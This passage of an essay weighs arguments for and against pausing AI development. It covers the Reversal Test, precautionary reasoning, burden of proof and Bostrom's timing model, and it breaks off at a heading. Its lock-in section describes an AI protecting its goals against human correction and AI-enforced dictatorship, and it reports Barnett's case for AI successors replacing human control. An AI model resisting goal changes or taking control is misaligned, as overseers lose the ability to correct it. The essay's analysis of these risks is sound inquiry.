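Postrel and Deutsch were writing about society in general. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, applied similar ideas to AI and listed both writers among his "patron saints". Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". He thinks growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that technology is the only lasting source, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. Without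 growth, he expects people to fight over what there is until their society collapses. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it would cost lives.

This adds to Deutsch's argument the premise that AI is becoming the main way people create knowledge. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, defends this premise more carefully. Advocates of a pause often say they like technology and make an exception only for AI. Barnett thinks this exception will become less credible as AI accounts for more of economic growth. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates about tenfold, and most new inventions would then depend on it. He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was only one technology but would soon become necessary for most others.

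Journalists accused Andreessen of inventing his opponents. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* called them a straw man, since most of his critics like technology in general. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Their reply was fair in 2023, when the best-known proposal covered a handful of very large training runs. It is less convincing now, because scientists use the same general-purpose models that the stricter proposals would stop companies from improving. But people would still have years of work finding uses for existing models. The comparison with electricity in 1880 would be closer if working power stations had already existed and someone had proposed banning bigger ones.

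A more serious gap in Deutsch's argument is that it relies on people correcting their mistakes, while MIRI expects the first serious mistake with superintelligence to leave nobody able to correct it. Deutsch raises the possibility that all of morality follows from one rule, that people must never destroy the means of correcting mistakes. An advocate of a pause could adopt that rule unchanged. Andreessen avoids the problem by declaring that people will always be "the masters of technology", which is what his opponents doubt.

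Postrel's categories don't fit the advocates of a slowdown well either. Yudkowsky and Soares want the most drastic halt, but they also want scientists to create people more intelligent than any who have ever lived, which no reactionary would accept. Amodei wants something much less drastic, yet he fits her picture of a technocrat better, because under his proposal authorities would decide when each new model could go ahead. But Postrel's dynamists also need predictable rules, so a published safety standard that any company could meet would probably trouble her less than an agency that decided each case as it liked.

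Hayek's point about scattered knowledge is also weaker here than it was against petrol rationing. A few companies build frontier AI, and evaluators working inside them could learn much of what matters about a particular model. The point is much stronger against a ban on research that might lead to superintelligence, because officials would have to guess which ideas would matter.

### Is it progress to refuse one technology?

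Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone, who run the campaign group PauseAI US, reject the idea that they oppose progress. In *Pausing AI Is Progress*, they recall the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in mid-air. The aircraft was new and complex, but passengers mostly want progress in aviation to mean safer flights. Elmore and De Simone say people who want to accelerate AI make two errors. They put all technologies in a single category regardless of what each does, and they look back at the technologies that succeeded and assume the next will too.

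They argue that superintelligence would differ from a steam engine or a smartphone because it could have goals of its own and pursue them better than people can. They compare it to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Ice Age Europe, where Neanderthals already lived. A Neanderthal who welcomed the newcomers because earlier changes had gone well would have been reasoning from the wrong examples.

This argument answers the claim that anyone who refuses one technology must be hostile to technology in general. A country can ban a dangerous drug and still run a large medical research programme. But the argument doesn't fully answer Barnett, who argues that AI may come to supply most other progress, so refusing it would mean giving up far more than refusing one drug would.

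Elmore and De Simone also make their position harder to defend by asking for much more than safety. They suggest that before anyone considers building superintelligence, the world might need trustworthy institutions, plans for mass unemployment, broad consent (for instance through a global referendum), and a cultural shift toward thinking more deeply about the future. Such a shift would be hard to certify, and each condition would give someone another reason to refuse permission. Postrel's charge of stasis therefore applies much better to their version of a pause than to one that ends when developers pass a safety test.

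### Hanson on fear of the future

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of a strange future. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson (2023) observes that human cultures vary enormously and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years bring now. People might then live alongside powerful descendants whose values they found repellent, and who would be "unaligned" in Hanson's terms even if nobody ever built an advanced AI.

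Hanson then compares this future with the one in which a single AI improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. The second future differs in that the AI is made of metal instead of flesh, the change happens faster, and one system causes it instead of a whole society. Hanson doubts that the material matters much and finds the sudden takeover implausible, but he admits that a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of new minds to respect the property of people it no longer needed. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that people fill the gaps in their knowledge of future AI with prejudice and fear of change.

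Hanson argues that people would have voted against most of the changes that made them better off if they had seen them coming. They usually didn't see them coming because they dismissed vivid accounts of the future as science fiction. Nuclear energy, he says, was an exception. About fifty years before he wrote, the public thought it could see a nuclear future clearly and more or less voted against it. Something similar happened with human genetic engineering. Chatbots have now given everyone another clear view of the future, and Hanson fears that the world will vote to stop this change, then the next big one, "and so on until progress grinds to a halt".

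Stopping such changes would also take a great deal of power. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that nobody chose the rise of agriculture. Groups that farmed outcompeted groups that didn't, and the result was a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. He names three things that could in principle stop this kind of competition: a world government, very strong coordination between countries, or weapons technology that heavily favours defence. A world government strong enough to keep AI from changing human values could probably block many other changes too, so a critic can argue that a ban on one technology could lead to a freeze on change in general.

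Hanson's diagnosis fits some people badly. Jack Clark was a technology journalist before he co-founded Anthropic, and in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) he says he came to fear AI reluctantly, after a lifelong fascination with technology. He compares AI to a shape in a dark room that people hope is a pile of clothes on a chair, and he thinks it is a real creature. One reader told Hanson that he and his friends welcome new technology but think superhuman AI might end the human race. The source of a fear also doesn't determine whether the danger is real.

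His prediction that one refusal will lead to another also has a mixed record. The countries that turned against nuclear power and the genetic engineering of humans went on to build the internet, smartphones and language models. Grace's list of technologies that societies have held back suggests the same, since none of those decisions stopped innovation in general.

The investor Peter Thiel would dispute how well those countries did. He has argued for years that progress slowed around 1970 in almost everything except computing, and he regards AI as one of the few large exceptions. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025, Thiel warned that leaders could use constant talk of catastrophe to win support for a world government that would promise peace and safety and keep technology from advancing. He calls the ruler of such a government the Antichrist. If Thiel is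 right about stagnation, halting AI would close the main field that earlier restrictions left open, so it would be less reassuring that innovation survived past refusals. His warning is a good reason to look closely at who would enforce a pause, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is safe, because leaders can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

### What history can show

Hanson's more recent post, *This Time Is Always Different*, relies less on psychology. He accepts that each big change probably did risk enormous losses. But people who feared disaster have often blocked a change in some region for a time, and on average those regions have done badly. He therefore wants concrete reasons to think a particular change is unusually dangerous before anyone blocks it. This demand is reasonable, and it is a stronger argument than the claim that opponents of AI are merely frightened.

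The examples are harder to agree on. When a reader asked for a change that opponents had blocked indefinitely, Hanson named nuclear energy. The reader replied that the United States alone still had 94 working reactors, and Hanson answered that the potential had been vastly larger. Both could be right, but many countries use nuclear energy, even if at less than its full potential, so it is an example of slow adoption more than of a permanent ban.

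Hanson's evidence is weaker because it comes from regional bans, while the proposed pause would be global. When one country blocks a technology, its voters can see what they are missing in neighbouring countries and change their minds. If the whole world paused AI, there would be no neighbour to learn from. That also makes a global pause more worrying, because a mistaken one would be harder to notice. Nor could any collection of past cases include human extinction, the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because every historian belongs to a species that survived all its earlier technologies.

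Hanson now believes the world is going bad because of too many large cultural changes, but he sees little prospect of slowing change overall and no point in blocking a few changes at random. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella introduces him as believing that humanity is losing its ability to adapt, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order unless it changes course. An advocate of a pause would say that AI isn't a random choice, because it could cause so much other change.

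### Barnett on human dominance

Barnett questions why the survival of human control should matter so much. Farming brought war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations, so a tribe of hunter-gatherers would have been right to see it as the end of their world. But their world was a small part of a larger one that went on without them. Barnett thinks humans are in a similar position today. AI may threaten the world that living people grew up in, and he would accept that loss in exchange for progress, just as he is glad his ancestors did.

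Barnett expects future AIs to be a new class of sapient beings, with relationships, discoveries and joys of their own. If so, insisting that humans stay in charge would be like insisting that one tribe represents all of humanity. "Human control" could then mean little more than keeping one species, with the values it happens to hold now, in power over everyone else. Barnett hopes for peaceful coexistence and would call a violent takeover a terrible tragedy. Rather than halt AI development, he would give AIs legal rights and a place in society, and restrain anyone, human or AI, who threatens violence.

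Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that humans have passed on more of their behaviour through culture than through DNA for at least ten thousand years. On his view, AIs that learn from human culture are in this sense our descendants, and natural selection doesn't favour creatures that fight their descendants for being strange. This is a weak reason to welcome them. Natural selection explains which traits spread, but not what people should want. Most people would refuse to have as many children as possible, even though natural selection would favour it.

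Barnett's historical comparison is stronger, but it depends heavily on who is judging the trade. He can be glad that his ancestors took it because they survived it. The tribes that farmers wiped out got nothing in exchange, and they have no descendants to say whether it was worthwhile. If superintelligence killed everyone, all living people would be in the same position as those tribes, including the patients whom faster progress was supposed to save.

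Earlier changes also left humans in charge of the next one. People who lived with slavery could eventually campaign against it, and those who suffered under kings could overthrow them. Assadi's account of agriculture shows that this control was always loose, because nobody steered the whole process. Even so, armies and economies needed people, and a society that treated its members too badly risked revolt or defeat. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist interviewed by Robert Wiblin, thinks liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. On his account, once machines can do the work and the fighting, states will no longer need those citizens. His argument doesn't require any AI to disobey its operators, and he puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%. The figure is one researcher's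 judgement, but the mechanism he describes is a good reason to doubt that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones.

Barnett would still have a case if AIs turned out to have rich lives and decent values. Nobody yet knows whether they will have experiences at all, and training might produce a capable system whose aims neither humans nor other AIs would value. Someone who cares as much about digital minds as about human ones might therefore want a delay to find out what kind of successors companies are making. Barnett replies that extra time doesn't guarantee better successors, because people might use it to build their biases and present social structures into AI. He concedes that a short design period of known length could bring some benefit if it had no other drawbacks, but he doubts that a real pause would work that way.

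### How superintelligence could freeze the future

The strongest reply to the freeze charge is that building superintelligence could cause the lock-in that some critics fear from a pause, and do so more firmly than any pause would. Elmore and De Simone warn of descendants "locked into a future over which they had no say". This could happen in several ways, only some of which involve an AI that escapes its developers.

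An AI might freeze human life by following a dictator's orders. A dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert, leak secrets or go on strike. He also grows old, and his successors may want something different. If AI systems did all this work, he would need the consent of far fewer people. The systems could watch everyone's messages for signs of opposition, and copies of the same system could enforce his instructions after his death. If his regime covered the whole world, there would be no foreign rival to defeat it or show its subjects a better life.

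Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary regime has a 2% chance of falling in any year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is practically zero. If AI reduced the yearly chance of falling to 0.01%, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). A lock-in could therefore outlast any government in history by removing most, though not all, of the ordinary ways regimes fall.

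A superintelligence with its own goals could also lock in the future, even without a human ruler. MIRI argues that a system pursuing a goal has reason to stop people from replacing that goal. Human values drift because each generation learns them imperfectly from the last, but a computer can store exact copies of a file and compare them to find errors. A system that protected its goals this way might still pursue them thousands of years later. It would keep solving problems and inventing technology, so the world might look dynamic even though nobody could change the goals that technology served.

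Elmore and De Simone describe a gentler kind of lock-in, in which superintelligence does what people want. It makes better decisions than they do, so they let it write laws and plan for the future, until they depend on it for every important choice. People would be alive and perhaps happy, but they would have become "a domesticated species". Andreessen expresses a similar fear in his manifesto. He quotes Nietzsche's description of the Last Man, who is comfortable, takes no risks and no longer creates anything. Andreessen thinks stagnation produces such people. He and the campaigners want to avoid much the same fate, but they disagree about whether AI would prevent it or cause it.

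A pause enforced by people looks much less permanent than these outcomes. Voters and governments can change their minds, treaties break down, and Carlsmith doubts that even a large coalition could hold dangerous AI back for decades. A society that wants to keep its future open therefore has some reason to prefer a reversible pause to building a machine that might permanently prevent people from changing course. The strength of this reason depends on how likely superintelligence is to lead to lock-in, which nobody can reliably estimate.

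### What the critics answer

Critics can accept that lock-in is a danger and still think a pause would make it worse. Barnett expects that governments would need extensive surveillance and coercion to stop a technology used throughout the economy, and that the controls would be far more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons. An authority that could inspect every large computer in the world, and used AI to read what it found, would have many of the tools a permanent dictatorship would need. This is a strong objection to an indefinite worldwide ban that extends to research, but a much weaker one to a rule that companies wait a few weeks between models, which would need inspectors in only a few buildings.

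Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies and lists central planning and regulatory capture among his enemies, so on his view the natural way to prevent lock-in is to let many companies build powerful AI. This could work if AI improves gradually and several developers stay close in capability, because each could check the others. But if one pulled far ahead through recursive self-improvement, it would win and the competition would end. Even if competition lasted, it might lead to the kind of future Assadi describes, in which rival systems push the world in a direction that nobody wanted or can stop.

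Other critics argue that alignment itself would lock in today's values. Hanson mocks the hope for AIs that are "fully totally enslaved" and do forever what people today would have wanted. Fixing the values of 2026 in all future machines would be like having fixed those of 1800, when slavery was widely accepted. Advocates of alignment can aim instead for systems that let people correct them, so that the machines' goals could change as people learned more. But the power to correct the machines would then belong to whoever controlled them, whether a careful developer, an elected government or a dictator.

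## Whether caution is a neutral choice

Hanson's complaint that alignment would fix today's values in all future machines is part of a broader criticism that choosing caution always favours some values over others. Advocates of a pause sometimes treat stopping as simply what sensible people do until they know more. Critics reply that a pause favours people who would lose most from sudden change over people who would lose most from waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a pause is even the safe option. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he describes a choice between "different risky trajectories", since people who forgo superintelligence still face disease, old age and the dangers of other new technologies. He likens building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If every option carries risk, anyone who recommends caution has to judge which risks matter most,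 and that judgement depends partly on their values.

### Two meanings of "status quo"

Critics often accuse pause advocates of status quo bias, but "status quo" can mean either the present state of the world, including today's AI models, jobs, governments and lifespans, or the present trend, in which companies build more capable models every few months. A pause would preserve much of the present state but break the trend.

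Each side can accuse the other of status quo bias, because "status quo" can mean either the present state of the world or its current direction. A critic can say that advocates of a pause prefer the world of 2026 only because it is familiar. An advocate can answer that critics are attached to a trend and regard it as natural because it is already under way. Grace noticed in 2022 that even people who worry about AI feel this attachment. Arguing for slower AI seems like obstructing someone else's project, so it "can feel like it has a higher burden of proof" than working on one's own. But the trend is no more natural than a pause would be, since it depends on investors buying chips and researchers training models.

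Neither pausing AI development nor continuing it would keep everything the same. During a pause, people would still grow old, rival countries would change governments, and businesses would find new uses for existing models. If AI kept advancing on its current trend, much of what people now think of as normal life might disappear within a few years.

Psychologists have good evidence that status quo bias is common. Bostrom and another philosopher, Toby Ord, reviewed some of it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Their preferences depended heavily on which service they already had. In the group with much more reliable electricity, 60.2% chose to keep their service, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58.3% chose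 to keep their less reliable service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

A study like this makes bias more plausible in general, but it can't show that a particular person is biased about AI. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, so a critic also has to show that the person lacks a good reason for the preference. Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this.

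### The Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord developed the test for a debate about using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence. Many people thought this would have bad consequences even if it were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to lower intelligence safely. Hardly anyone thinks so. People who reject both changes must believe that human intelligence is already at about the best possible level, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

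The Reversal Test is a general rule for anything that can vary by degrees. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in either direction would have bad consequences overall, they have to explain why no change to it could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a graph shows how good the results of AI progress would be at each speed. If the curve is rising at the present speed, slightly faster progress would be better, and if it is falling, slightly slower progress would be. Both changes make things worse only if the present speed is exactly at a peak, and most curves have few peaks. So anyone who thinks that both faster and slower progress would be worse has to explain why the present speed is right.

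People who oppose both speeding AI up and slowing it down need a reason to think the present pace is best, and some haven't thought much about it. Grace reports that around 2022, refusing to speed AI up was a popular idea in AI safety circles, but people tended to dismiss slowing it down. A politician who opposes every pause but wouldn't subsidise faster training is in the same position. Bostrom and Ord accept that some quantities, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, are probably near their best value because evolution has adjusted them. Nothing similar has adjusted the speed of AI. It depends on how much money investors have, how many chips manufacturers can make and how hard the companies compete, and there is no reason why these should produce the best pace for humanity.

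Bostrom and Ord point out that the United States might reasonably keep its old units even though the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Similarly, many of the people Grace describes expected an attempt to slow AI to fail, or to help less careful developers. They objected to the available ways of slowing AI, and could consistently say that a slower pace would be better if someone could achieve it safely.

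An advocate of slower progress passes the test easily, because he thinks a change in one direction would be an improvement. Andreessen, who wants AI to go faster, passes it for the same reason, so the test can't show which of them is right. Critics are therefore mistaken if they think wanting to slow AI is itself a sign of status quo bias.

The test is more awkward for some advocates of a halt when it is applied to AI's capability instead of its speed. Someone who opposes more capable models but would hate to lose the models of 2026 has to explain why AI should stop at about this level. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that a disaster becomes likely somewhere above the present level, and nobody knows where. Bostrom and Ord accept arguments from risk if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. They add that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because unforeseen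 results can be good as well as bad. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern people, it could not have foreseen music or literature. The example fits AI imperfectly, though, because the tribe would have become more intelligent itself, not built something more intelligent than its members.

Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. It therefore works better on a proposal to wait a few weeks between models than on a choice between a total ban and a race to superintelligence. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

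Bostrom and Ord also devised a Double Reversal Test, which uses both meanings of "status quo". They imagine a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and most people would want to use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear. People will become more intelligent than they were before the accident unless they deliberately damage their own brains, which almost nobody would want to do. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people are glad to keep the higher intelligence, they have a strong reason to use the therapy even without the poison.

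A similar story about AI can support either side. Suppose a discovery doubles the speed of AI progress, and governments introduce safety checks that bring it back to the old pace. Later the discovery stops helping. If you would keep the checks then, you probably have good reason to want them today. Now suppose a chip shortage slows AI down, and governments pay for extra research to make up for it. If you would keep paying after the shortage ended, you have good reason to want faster AI today. These stories are useful mainly because they lead people to judge a pace on its merits rather than on its familiarity.

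### The precautionary principle and its rival

Some advocates of caution would say that they need no theory of the best pace, because the precautionary principle is reason enough to wait. This principle, which Deutsch tried to turn into an argument for innovation, has weak and strong versions. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains that the weak version covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, while the strong version covers other threats too and shifts the burden of proof, so that people who want to do something new have to prove that it is safe.

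Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle is useless because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that it "leads in no direction at all". The principle forbids training a more capable model, which might lead to loss of control, but it also forbids pausing, which might delay cures or let a less careful country take the lead. People who think it gives them a clear answer have usually overlooked the risks of one option. Someone who takes the present state as normal will notice what AI might destroy, while someone who takes continued technological progress as normal will notice the benefits a pause might prevent. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein recommends weighing costs against benefits instead.

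But in *Laws of Fear* and *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein defends a narrower principle for cases in which the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably say how likely it is. Officials may then reasonably take special measures against that outcome, as long as they consider the costs of those measures and the dangers they create. The strictest approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

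Frontier AI seems to fit Sunstein's conditions well, because estimates of extinction risk vary so widely. At worst, going ahead kills everyone, whereas a six-month pause would normally do much less harm, so the narrower principle favours the pause. It gives weaker support to an indefinite worldwide ban, because at worst that might lead to a permanent dictatorship.

Humanity could also die out during a pause, for example in an engineered pandemic that better AI might have helped to stop. The worst outcome is then equally bad under every option, so maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, gives no reason to prefer one. An advocate of a pause has to argue that extinction is more likely if companies go ahead, which requires at least a rough judgement about probabilities. Most people would probably accept such a judgement for a short pause, since a pandemic of that kind is unlikely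 to arrive in any particular six months. The judgement is much harder to make for a fifty-year ban.

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in the mid-2000s as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should rely on the best available science rather than popular fears, count the benefits lost as well as the dangers avoided, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm. Like Postrel and Deutsch, More values trial and error, and he thinks strict precaution would have prevented most of the discoveries people now rely on.

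More's principle is no more neutral than the one it replaces, since it starts by ranking one kind of freedom very highly. It also does not clearly rule out slowing AI, because a person who sincerely puts the risk of extinction at 10% could call a long delay proportionate. More puts immediate and fairly certain threats ahead of distant and uncertain ones, which favours the patients who are dying now. He also puts irreversible effects ahead of temporary ones, which favours preventing extinction. His principle and Sunstein's narrower one therefore differ less in practice than their names suggest, and applying either requires a separate estimate of the danger.

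### Does a pause harm people or fail to help them?

Readers of Bostrom's paper argued online about whether a pause would harm people who die waiting for a cure. One reader, who wants faster AI, wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another, who defended regulation, answered that these people would only miss a benefit. You can sue a factory if something it releases gives you cancer, but you can't sue a scientist for retiring a year before she would have discovered the cure.

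The supporter of faster AI rejected this comparison, arguing that a government that bans research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, and that the gunman plainly harms the patient. The defender of regulation agreed about the gunman but denied that force was what mattered, because a surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient. The defender added that forcing a scientist to retire harms her, but that people who might have used her discoveries had no right to her work. The defender later conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, and argued only that the disease, not the regulator, was responsible.

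The disagreement is partly about wording, which can change people's choices a lot. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When researchers offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of people chose to save the 200. Another group heard the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% chose the gamble. People were more willing to gamble to avoid deaths than to save lives. So someone who sees deaths from old age as losses that AI could prevent may be readier to take a chance on AI than someone who sees them as a normal part of life, even if both expect the same results.

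The distinction between harm and a missed benefit is more than wording, though. Most people think that blocking a rescue is worse than not attempting one and needs a better reason. When Anthropic chose to postpone training its next model, it stopped nobody else from looking for cures. The Sanders–Casar bill would threaten people with prison, so its sponsors need a stronger justification than Anthropic did.

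Supporters of a ban on AI might be able to justify it even if people die because of the delay. If an ambulance were about to drive through a crowd, most people would want the police to stop it, even if the patient inside then died. Whether a ban is more like the police stopping that ambulance or a gunman stopping an ordinary one depends on how much danger AI poses to everyone else. One supporter of faster AI admitted that his case depends in large part on the risk being low. Calling the delay a harm is fair to the people who would die, but an argument about the risk is still needed.

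### Who has to prove what

The defender of regulation had a practical reason for objecting to the word "harm". People usually demand more evidence for a policy that does harm than for one that merely fails to help, so calling a policy harmful shifts the burden of proof onto its defenders.

Belrose argued in 2023 that the burden of proof falls on advocates of a pause, because governments let most new technologies go ahead without one. Barnett adds that governments tend to restrict technology too much. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he says he can hardly name a technology that society clearly regulates too little, and he expects AI to be no different. He describes this as his personal bias. His presumption is a reasonable starting point for ordinary products, but it gives little guidance on a technology that might kill people other than its buyers.

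Grace argues that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so requiring them to be more careful takes away nothing they were entitled to. In the survey she cites, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. She doubts that any responsible developer could be confident enough in their own judgement to ignore that estimate. She also thinks slowing a dangerous technology is a good idea on most views of the world, while racing a rival to build it is good only if a rather specific theory is right. Hanson and Deutsch would dispute this, since they think societies that hold back new technology usually suffer for it.

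Existing law doesn't settle the matter, because societies already use both rules. A company can usually release a new app without asking anyone, but it has to test a new drug before selling it. The difference roughly follows how bad a mistake would be. One way to apply this to AI is to let *p* be the chance that going ahead would cause a disaster, and suppose the disaster would be *D* times as bad as halting AI needlessly. If a halt would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* being greater than 1/(1 + *D*).

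If halting needlessly and failing to prevent a disaster are equally bad, advocates of a halt have to show that disaster is more likely than not. If a disaster would be 99 times as bad, a risk above 1% is enough to justify a halt. But if a halt would prevent only one disaster in ten, the risk has to be above about 9% (1/(1 + 9.9)). Someone who expects rivals to ignore a pause should therefore ask for stronger evidence of danger before supporting one. The burden of proof in this sense depends on how bad each mistake would be and how well the policy would work, so people with different values will set it differently, and no starting point is neutral.

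### What advocates of caution can say

Advocates of a pause have several replies to the charge that caution isn't neutral, but some are weaker if the pause becomes permanent. A permanent halt would also be irreversible, and it could even count as an existential catastrophe, since humanity might lose much of its potential. Grace thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, because she expects delays to be finite by default, and she finds the fear that AI research would never restart hard to understand. Still, a reply is weaker if it depends on her being right.

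The simplest reply to the charge that caution is not neutral is to accept it and admit to having values. Häggström takes a side in *Full speed ahead*, where he says he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Grace, Elmore and De Simone think people can love technology and still be choosy about it. Grace compares refusing dangerous AI to refusing radioactive toothpaste.

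Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the effects on people who already exist. In the discussion below the paper, he says that he wouldn't defend this as a complete account of morality, but thinks it deserves a voice in a "moral parliament" of different views. One critic there was sure that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, although a strict person-affecting view gives little reason to mind that no more people would be born. A supporter of Bostrom's approach replied that birth rates are falling around the world and that people mostly spend their money on themselves and their living relatives. This is good evidence that people care less about distant generations than about their own families, but not that they would accept having no future generations, because someone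 who doesn't want children can still be glad that other people have them.

Advocates of a pause can fully answer the charge of false neutrality by admitting that their position rests on values, whether or not the pause would be permanent. But this admission gives others no reason to share those values, and advocates who make it can no longer treat caution as the obvious choice for everyone.

Advocates of a pause can argue that people with many different values should fear extinction more than an unnecessary delay, because only extinction is irreversible. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, disputes how unequal the two mistakes are. He supports faster AI largely because of what it could do for billions of people alive today. He agrees that it would be an "absolute disaster" for those people if AI systems replaced humanity. But he denies that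 this would be as bad as losing every future life, since the loss would fall on the present generation and the AI systems would still exist.

Even if Barnett is right about that, killing everyone alive is far worse than delaying AI needlessly for a year. The difference shrinks as the delay gets longer. If a pause never ended, everyone alive today would die of something else, and people who hoped AI would let them live for centuries would lose almost as much as they would in an AI catastrophe. On an impersonal view, which counts everyone who may ever live, a permanent halt could also waste most of the future, although people would still be around to change their minds. This reply therefore supports a pause that actually ends much more strongly than a permanent one.

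**"Waiting keeps everyone's options open."** People who want superintelligence can still have it after a pause, but once it exists, nobody who objects can undo it. Waiting could be fair to people with different values because it doesn't force one group's irreversible choice on the rest. It also gives them time to learn. Grace points out that one extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go to something useful. Relations between countries can change in that time, and so can public opinion, which shifted within weeks when Covid spread in early 2020.

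Waiting is not entirely fair, however, because it doesn't keep everyone's options open. A healthy thirty-year-old loses little from a two-year pause, but someone with a fatal illness may lose the only chance of a cure. A short pause that let medical uses of AI continue could reduce this unfairness but not remove it. If the pause became permanent, the argument would fail, because nobody could ever use the options that waiting was meant to preserve. This reply depends more than any other on a reliable way to end the pause.

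**"Nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent."** Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the important fact that patients normally agree to an operation, whereas AI companies have not asked the people they might kill. When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that the patient would make the final decision, and that his paper could help people to choose whoever ought to decide. He also expects that the actual decision process will be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company that goes ahead on the basis of the result.

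Taken literally, a demand for everyone's consent would also rule out a pause, because some dying people would never agree to one. Advocates can reply that a company creates a new danger, while a pause leaves people with dangers they already had. This reply revives the argument about harms and missed benefits, and it is hard to defend when a ban blocks a cure. A more modest demand is that no private company should take a serious risk of extinction without public authority. This demand would still make sense if permanent delay were irreversible, since it would also apply to anyone who wanted to make a ban permanent. It doesn't settle what the public should choose, and who should speak for the public is a separate problem.

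The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, that humanity's existence must never be a stake in a gamble. He thought modern technology had become so powerful that people should take predictions of disaster more seriously than predictions of happiness. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to save a country from a terrible evil, but not to improve lives that were already bearable. On this view, no cure or increase in wealth could justify even a small risk of extinction from AI.

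Jonas's rule holds up better than the other arguments for caution if a pause turns out to be permanent, because its aim is for humanity to go on existing, and humanity can do that without superintelligence. But following the rule would demand a great sacrifice from people who would otherwise live longer. Bostrom could reply that ageing kills everyone, so AI medicine would save people from a terrible evil, not just improve their lives. Jonas would probably have disagreed, because he thought death was partly a blessing that makes room for new people who see the world afresh. His rule also protects what he considered the essence of humanity, not only its survival.

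This is close to what critics mean when they say a pause treats present human life as good. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, worried, for example, that much longer lives might be worse ones, but also said it wouldn't want to shorten the present average lifespan. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who rejects both changes should explain why people now live for about the right length of time. An advocate of a pause can avoid this problem by adopting only the part of Jonas's rule about survival.

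Even that part doesn't always favour a pause. Bostrom thinks the risk of extinction from other technologies will probably grow, and superintelligence could reduce it. If an engineered virus became more likely than AI to kill everyone, and only better AI could stop the virus, a follower of Jonas would have to support building the AI.

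## How many years of delay would be worth their cost

How soon a follower of Jonas, or anyone willing to trade one risk against another, should want better AI depends on how large each danger is and how fast it changes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom attempts to quantify that trade in unusual detail. He calculates how long people alive today should want to wait if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. On his main assumptions, the best delay is often a year or two and seldom more than fifteen years. On other assumptions that are at least as reasonable, the same formula gives several decades.

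### Surgery or Russian roulette

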